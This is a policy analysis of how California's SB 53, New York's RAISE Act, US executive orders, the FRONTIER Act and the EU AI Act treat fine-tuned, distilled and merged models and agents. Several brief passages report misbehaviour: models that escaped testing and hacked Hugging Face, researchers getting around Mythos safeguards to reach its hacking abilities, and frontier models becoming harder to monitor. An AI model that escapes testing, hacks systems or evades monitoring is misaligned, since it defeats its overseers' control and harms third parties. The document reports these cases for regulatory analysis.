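A company that does most of a model's training can still fall below the threshold. Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5. Cursor would be a frontier developer only if that 85 percent reached the threshold by itself, which would require the model's total compute to be about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

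### When a modified model needs a new report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large frontier developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The state can penalize a large frontier developer for failing to follow its own procedure.

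This has an advantage over the EU's one-third rule because it can cover dangerous modifications that use too little compute to reach a threshold. A company could, for example, commit to publishing a new report whenever a model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge rises by a certain amount.

A company could also write a lax procedure, or relax a strict one when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 allows material changes to the framework if the company publishes them with a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Given that record, letting companies decide which modifications they must disclose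 is a serious weakness.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, so they have no written procedure for deciding which modifications are substantial. They still have to publish the basic facts about a substantially modified version of a model.

The duty to publish applies only when a developer deploys a model, which means giving outsiders access to use, alter or copy it, or to build it into other software. A company can modify a model for its own staff without publishing anything. A large frontier developer must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services.

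*More on SB 53* warned that the original developer might have to update its report whenever someone else substantially altered its model, perhaps without its knowledge. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked legislators to rule this out explicitly. The enacted text contains no such exemption, but one is probably unnecessary for transparency reports, because the report is due when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and the original developer does not deploy a version that someone else made and released.

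The duty to report incidents is less clear. A developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, a phrase that could cover incidents involving modified copies. New York's governor seems to have expected reports about modified models. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.

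Before release, a large developer that plans to publish a model's weights should also consider foreseeable modifications by others in its assessment. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable and material risks from deploying a model, and deployment includes letting others modify it. SB 53 thus preserves a little of SB 1047's duty toward derivatives, but it requires the developer only to explain and follow its approach, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited an unreasonably risky release.

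### Four derivatives under SB 53

These cases use a large developer's frontier model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Case | Is the result a frontier model? | Does its maker have duties because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The large developer fine-tunes its own model with 2 × 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes, including a new transparency report if the change is substantial |
| A startup fine-tunes an open copy of the model with 2 × 10^24 operations | Yes | No |
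| The large developer distills the model into a student trained from scratch with 8.6 × 10^24 operations | No | Almost none |
| A wealthy company merges two other companies' open models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations | Unclear | No |

If the large developer and the startup both removed the model's refusals to help with weapons, the large developer would have to apply its framework to the new version and summarize the risk assessment in its report, but the startup could publish its version without telling anyone.

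Supporters of regulating companies can defend this difference for ordinary fine-tuning. The original developer has already assessed most of the model's abilities, and the startup probably lacks the staff to assess them again. The defense is weaker when someone cheaply removes safeguards, since the original assessment may have relied on those safeguards.

A company with $50 billion in revenue could fine-tune the same open model as the startup and would also have no duties, because it wouldn't have used 10^26 operations of its own. SB 53 exempts almost all modifiers, not just the small ones that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to leave alone. *More on SB 53* predicts that large companies will routinely license and customize other companies' frontier models, and that California will then try to regulate the companies doing the customizing too.

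The distilled student falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model because the law doesn't mention distillation. The student's developer trained new weights, so the teacher's training was not an earlier stage of the same model. The clause that New York removed would have covered this student if its final run cost more than $5 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small model, OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Their proposal would require a large developer to disclose major new capabilities in such a model, whatever its training compute.

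The result changes if the large developer makes the small model by removing some of the teacher's weights and retraining the rest. The developer has then modified "a preceding foundation model", so the small model's total includes the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations and it is a frontier model. A company could sell two equally capable small models, one built from the teacher's weights and one trained from random weights, and have to publish a report on only the first.

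Some parts of SB 53 still apply to a student trained from scratch. The Act protects safety employees who report a catastrophic risk from the student, and it encourages the developer to report serious incidents involving it. If the company does not release the teacher, using it to generate training data is internal use, which the company's confidential risk assessments should cover.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to add the compute of the merged model's parents. It refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular. A narrow reading would count only one parent's 6 × 10^25 operations, while a broader reading, like the EU's rule for merged weights, would give 1.2 × 10^26. The wealthy company has no duties under either reading, because it used almost no compute to merge the models. The choice would matter if the company had trained both parents itself,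 because on the broader reading it could have used enough compute to be a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one.

### Objections to a revenue threshold

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. In their June 2025 report, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they called general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "undesirable given the current AI landscape". A size threshold can miss small companies such as DeepSeek, which can build influential and potentially risky models, and can cover large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

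SB 53 mostly avoids covering companies that are only exploring AI, because a company must also reach the compute threshold. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a risk framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover that laboratory, which has to spend the money before it can earn any.

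*More on SB 53* similarly argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when its developer has little revenue. The post also warns that companies may distort their growth to stay below a threshold, as French companies do to stay below fifty employees. Because the $500 million threshold counts revenue from every part of a business, it could also discourage a bank or retailer from training its own frontier model, though the post acknowledges that few such companies would want to, since licensing a model is much cheaper.

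The practical defense of exempting smaller companies is that the full duties are expensive and these companies rarely train frontier models. Legislators left the exemption open to revision, accepting in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

In their letter to the committee, the business groups asked California to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They also asked that frontier developers have no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, while acknowledging that such modifications could increase risk. In the passages the committee quoted, the groups proposed no duties for the companies that make these modifications. A law that covered small developers but not modifiers would leave nobody responsible for the added risk.

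For derivatives, the revenue threshold matters less than the requirement that a company use 10^26 operations of its own. If California abolished the revenue threshold, the startup that fine-tuned a frontier model and the company that merged two smaller ones would still have no duties.

### Where New York's law differs

The amended RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four definitions almost word for word. Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models and the systems built on them therefore have the same status in both states, although New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

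New York defines a "person" more broadly than California does, to include a group of persons "acting in concert". If two companies with the same owner each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, New York would probably count them as one person that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In California, the companies could argue that neither is a frontier developer, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention their compute. A startup that only downloads and fine-tunes a published model is not acting in concert with the model's developer, so New York's definition would not treat the two as one person.

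| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it or having reason to believe it occurred |
| Risk framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes "in detail" how the company handles the risks |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
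| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law |
| Whistleblower protection | In the same Act | Not in the Act |
| Academic research | No specific exemption | Exempt at accredited New York colleges and universities |

A large frontier developer in New York must renew its disclosure statement every two years, after a material change, or when ownership of the model is transferred. The penalty for operating without a statement applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. But the penalty is for lacking a statement "as required by this section", and only large frontier developers must file one. This weakens the argument that "any person" includes a wealthy company running a modified model.

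The New York law also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for a harm. A developer would probably make that argument if a third party had removed the safeguards from the developer's model.

Rulemaking may create the greatest practical difference between the two laws. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can issue rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could, for example, explain what counts as a substantial modification without waiting for the legislature. California gave no agency a comparable general power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report.

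### Revising California's definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Orrick explains that this process is meant to keep the law focused on well-resourced companies as cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold. The Assembly committee expected that the department could also recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute or revenue.

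The department must consider whether a definition lets people know early that the law covers them, is simple to apply, and produces a result outsiders can verify. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and listen to companies, academics and the open-source community. These criteria conflict for derivatives. A company can easily calculate its fine-tuning compute in advance, but outsiders may be unable to check the figure. A capability test would better identify dangerous derivatives, but nobody can run it until the modified model exists.

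The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no completed recommendations as of August. The legislature must also vote on any change. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend thresholds by delegated act. The Center wants Congress to commission a definition that follows changes in dangerous capabilities.

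After its models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which the company had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law hadn't covered the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called that omission a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

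The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts as a realized catastrophic risk only if the harm is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deception of the developer can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed several of these categories to actual harm while the bill was under debate. The law can therefore miss a serious incident even when it covers the company whose model was involved.

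Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 so far. In December, a bill called the Assure Act proposed placing third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extending California's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

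## The view that officials should name the models: US executive orders and EU designation

California's threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature votes to change it, however capable the models below it become. Some governments have therefore turned to designation, in which officials decide that a particular model is covered whatever its training compute. Derivatives are a large part of the case for designation, because legislators can't foresee every way of adding abilities to an existing model with little compute. An official who has test results can designate a model without knowing how the developer added its abilities.

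A company can calculate its training compute in advance but may be unable to predict an official's decision. The EU limits this drawback by publishing its criteria, but since 2023 the US federal government has moved from a public compute threshold to classified tests and letters to individual companies.

### Two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined dangerous models by what they could do, then used compute to decide who had to report. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, applies in many contexts, and "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023).

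The phrase about easy modification made the original developer answerable for some derivatives before anyone had made them. If a little fine-tuning would turn a harmless model into a useful assistant for weapons work, the original already met the definition, even if it had safeguards such as refusals and filters. But the parameter minimum excluded small models, however capable they were. The 30-billion-parameter student from the earlier distillation example would have been large enough, but a 7-billion-parameter student would not.

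In practice, the compute thresholds mattered more than the definition. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, under technical conditions that the Commerce Department would set. Until it did, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore meet the definition without its developer having to report anything, if it was trained with less compute than the threshold.

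The thresholds made no provision for fine-tuning. Suppose a company took a general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and trained it on DNA and protein sequences with another 10^24. The total would be below the general threshold of 10^26. The added training would be ten times the biological threshold, but most of the data used to train the finished model would still be ordinary text. The order didn't settle whether the biological threshold applied to the whole model or only to the new training, so it was unclear whether the company would have to report. The drafters knew that later training could be a problem, since they asked Commerce to study the risks of people fine-tuning openly available models or removing their safeguards.

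### Commerce's rules of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations. The bureau defined training to include fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to each run, so a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would apparently have had to report only if its own run was that large. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

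The same bureau had issued its AI Diffusion Rule a few days earlier. The rule added export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted openly released weights. The exemption was hard to avoid, since anyone abroad could already download those weights, but it left the models usually used to make derivatives uncontrolled. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

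### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

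The order contains no compute figure and no rule on modified versions. In principle, this suits derivatives well, because a merged or distilled model qualifies if it scores high enough, just as a model trained from scratch does. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was.

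But a benchmark can only identify models that somebody tests, and taking part is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. If a firm fine-tunes an open model and doesn't come forward, its version will probably never be tested. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not identify a derivative that was unusually good at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

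The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), they reportedly did so early that month, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A company that fine-tunes a covered model therefore has no public rule for determining whether the new version needs another review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers, whose models other firms can most freely modify, were largely left out of the preview.

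The administration can reasonably defend keeping the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on published test questions, and the questions might help attackers. But those reasons don't explain why it won't publish the rest, such as whether a modified version counts as a new model.

### The letter that withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

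Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the instrument an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular item. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic considered the flaws in its safeguards minor and common to other companies' models.

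The letter named the models, and a later letter called them the "Covered Models", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The published extracts contain no capability test, no compute figure and nothing about fine-tuned or distilled versions. Lutnick's letter did cover two closely related models, since Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). But it bound only Anthropic, so another company that had already trained a student model on Fable's outputs could presumably have kept selling it to foreign customers.

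On 26 June Lutnick issued a second letter, which exempted certain trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but, according to Mayer Brown, left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The restricted version came back before the public one, which suggests that the decision depended at least as much on who would have access as on what the model could do, and a compute threshold can't take access into account.

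Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no published order required it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says this confirmed that the voluntary program was really a system of preapproval.

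The legal basis is doubtful. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Between 2009 and 2014 it had also issued three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Commerce could in principle have put the models in a listed export category, but the category for model weights disappeared with the Diffusion Rule, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

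If courts accept the government's theory, officials could reach derivatives more easily than under any of the compute-threshold laws. Mayer Brown warns that any company with an AI product for finding software vulnerabilities could receive a similar letter. That could include a small firm that had only fine-tuned an open model, regardless of its revenue or how little compute it had used, and the firm could not know beforehand. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and none was required.

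Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical features that concern it, it could instead publish a control in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. All developers, including those who modify other companies' models, would then know which features to look for.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Commerce Department an explicit power to restrict a model. Like the state laws, it starts from a fixed compute threshold. The introduced text misprints the threshold as ten times 26, or 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant 10^26.

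The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification, without California's separate condition about the compute that "the person has used". This makes it somewhat harder for a startup to argue that its light fine-tuning of an open frontier model creates no duties. The heavier duties start at $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years.

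The bill, unusually, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. The original developer would therefore have to publish a new report when it made derivatives possible, before any existed. As under SB 1047, the assessment would come while the developer could still withhold the weights.

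A new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must consider better algorithms when setting the thresholds, yet better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

The bill deals with dangerous derivatives mainly through emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also apply to many models derived from that model, unless the order provided otherwise.

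| Derivative of a model named in an order | Does the order apply to it? | Is its maker bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuned, compressed or merged version | Yes | Yes |
| A version that an independent startup fine-tunes from published weights | Yes | No |
| A student that an independent company trains largely on the model's outputs after the order | Yes | No |
| A student trained on the outputs before the order | No | No |

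The last two columns differ because an order binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. An independent startup isn't acting in concert with a developer merely by downloading its model. The secretary could name the startup's version in a separate order only if the startup counted as a frontier developer and the version as a frontier model, which rules out a distilled student below 10^26 operations. The bill's wording is thus broader than any earlier American definition, but an order often wouldn't bind the people most likely to make a dangerous derivative of an open model.

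The bill's procedure is much more demanding than the one Lutnick used in June. A first order could last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the public would see final orders with sensitive details removed. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration might still claim that a letter like June's was lawful, since the concern stated in that letter was foreign military intelligence.

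The bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets. This part of the bill defines a developer as anyone who trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum compute, which would seem to include a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, but the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, California could no longer close the gap in its own law by requiring modifiers to report catastrophic risks, even where the federal law required nothing of them. States could still regulate how people use AI systems.

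Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would exempt small developers that modify models from even the basic duties. The June 2026 draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework proposed by then, but harmful on balance because of the override.

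Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later step. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Designation under the AI Act

The European Commission has been able to designate general-purpose models as having systemic risk since the AI Act's rules on them began to apply. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can do so if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

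Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
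- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The Act assigns no weights to these criteria. A distilled student will usually look small and unremarkable on the first three, so the case for designating it has to rest on test results or reach. If the student in the earlier example, with its total of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, matched the most advanced models on a wide range of evaluations, the Commission could still designate it. Its developer, already its provider, would then take on the full systemic-risk duties.

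Merged models are harder to designate. Suppose a company averages two models that other developers trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. The total of 6 × 10^24 is below the presumption threshold, but the Commission could still designate the merged model if it was capable enough. The Commission would also have to treat the merger as a significant change for anyone to be responsible for the model, because a company that only averages weights usually isn't a provider under the one-third rule.

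The test also compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, so as these improve, a derivative can become harder to designate on capability alone even if it remains just as dangerous. The Commission could instead rely on the model's impact, but the criteria for reach are based on the number of registered users. People who download an open derivative and run it on their own computers don't register, so a very popular one might have almost no registered users.

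The Commission also has to know about a derivative before it can designate it. The scientific panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the Union. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself. This works better than relying on notification, because the makers of many derivatives have no duty to notify. But a few dozen experts can't examine every modified model on a site like Hugging Face, so they will probably notice only the derivatives that attract attention.

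The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP so far, possibly because no such model has matched the most advanced ones. Without an example, nobody yet knows how the Commission would weigh a high benchmark score against a low compute total.

### The review of the 10^25 threshold

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it was still 10^25 in December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it.

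A higher threshold would make designation more important for derivatives, because the Commission would have to name any capable merged or fine-tuned model that the presumption no longer covered. It would be relying on a power it has not used, and would need to use it quickly enough to matter.

### Whether modifiers can predict a designation

In June, the US Commerce Department acted within days of the models' release, but no published rule would have allowed anyone outside the government to predict that those two models would be covered. The EU's criteria are public, and a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months or challenge the decision in court. But the Commission must make a reasoned case for each model separately, and by the time it does, others may have modified the model or trained new ones on its outputs.

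Unpredictability is a bigger problem for those who modify models than for the original developers. OpenAI could show officials its plans before launching GPT-5.6 and negotiate the terms. A hospital or a ten-person company that fine-tunes an open model has no such relationship with officials, and under the American framework it can't run the classified benchmark itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that an administration could use secret criteria to favor one company over another. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review for any restriction, including those on open-weight models.

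A designation may also come too late for an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran the model on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, the same letter would have stopped Anthropic from distributing further copies, but anyone who already had one could have kept using it, fine-tuning it or merging it with another model.

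## Do agents, tools and combined models fall outside every definition?

Compute thresholds and designations apply to models. But the incidents that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 involved agents, in which a scaffold lets a model run commands, search the web or call on other models. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so it adds nothing toward a threshold. However, someone may already have duties for the model inside the agent, and those duties may cover what the agent does. An agent is completely outside the law only if no such duties cover what it does and no rule on AI systems or their uses applies to it.

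### Models and systems in the AI Act

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke defines an AI system very broadly, as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act doesn't define an AI model in general, but under recital 97 a model isn't a system by itself and becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A language model's weights are therefore a model, and a coding agent that runs on them is a system.

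The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 apply only to models. Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that uses a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. An agent sold to do any kind of office work fits this definition, but the category has no compute threshold and no separate set of duties. The category matters mainly for deciding whether the agent counts as high-risk.

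The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes it an AI system, so the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't normally become the model's provider. Under the one-third rule, its modification amounts to zero FLOP. The Commission's broader test doesn't clearly change this, because it depends on whether the model's capabilities change significantly, and a scaffold makes the product more capable without changing the model. The company does become the provider of a system, even if it builds the agent only for its own staff, because a maker's own use of a system counts as putting it into service.

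### Duties that follow a model into a system

Recital 97 also keeps the rules on general-purpose models in force when a model forms part of a system, so developers cannot avoid them by selling only finished products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds its own model into a chatbot or phone app and offers that product in the EU has placed the model on the market, even if it never sells the model separately. If the developer instead supplies the model to another company in the EU that builds an agent with it, the developer is the provider of the model and the other company may be the provider of the agent.

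The developer of a systemic-risk model must therefore assess risks and report serious incidents for much of what agents do with it. The Commission counts an incident as serious if the model "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The word "indirectly" matters for agents because the harm often comes through software the model's developer didn't write.

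*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterward. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies have to answer these questions whether the fault lay in the model or in the scaffold.

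### Testing models with tools and scaffolds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter is the closest any of these regimes comes to regulating scaffolds through the model's developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the chapter requires providers of systemic-risk models to go beyond testing single questions and answers and evaluate what the models can do in practice, including as part of systems with tools or scaffolds.

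Appendix 3.2 of the Code is more specific. The provider's tests must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects people to use it, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The provider bases the expected use on the integrations it is planning and those it knows people use with similar models. A provider whose customers mostly build coding agents would therefore have to test its model as a coding agent.

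Under the Code, providers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They should also consider collusion with other AI systems and failures of coordination. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back. A provider that doesn't sign the Code still has to evaluate its model under the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how its own methods meet the same obligations.

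This covers familiar scaffolds well but new ones poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular combination of agent design, tools and working environment. Monitoring after release should catch some of these risks, but only once people have begun to use the agent. In addition, the Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so nobody has to test a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP inside a scaffold unless the Commission has designated it as one.

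### Rules on the agent itself

Other parts of the AI Act apply to an agent as a system. None of them depends on training compute.

| Rule | When it applies to an agent | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | The agent does something banned by Article 5, such as harmful manipulation or exploiting people's vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 for the original bans |
| Transparency | The agent interacts with people or generates content | 2 August 2026 |
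| High-risk uses | The agent's intended purpose is on the list in Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | The agent is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside safety approval under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the two high-risk dates from August 2026 and August 2027, so an agent that ranks job applicants has no high-risk duties yet. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems already on the market at the cut-off date mostly stay outside the high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model with a much more capable one could arguably be such a change, even though the agent's builder has trained nothing.

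The Omnibus also changed which agents the rules cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) newly bans products intended to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans products where such output is foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Someone who uses a small open image model to build an app for undressing people in photographs is therefore in breach, however little compute went into the model.

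For physical products, the Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". An agent that only assists users, automates tasks or improves a machine's performance doesn't have a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product. It can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

The Act has a separate exemption for scaffolds published under a free and open-source license, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules. Much of the software used to build agents is open-source, so its developers will often have no duties under the Act, but a company that turns it into a hiring product will have duties.

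### Agents that can do almost anything

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that high-risk status depends on an agent's field of use, not its architecture. This rule is easy to apply to an agent that only screens job applicants, but harder to apply to one that can do almost any office task.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) consider how the provider presents the system. If the provider's manuals, contracts and advertising describe an agent as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. A disclaimer alone doesn't change this. If a company's terms of service forbade using its agent for recruitment but its website showed the agent sorting CVs, the company would still have to comply with the high-risk rules.

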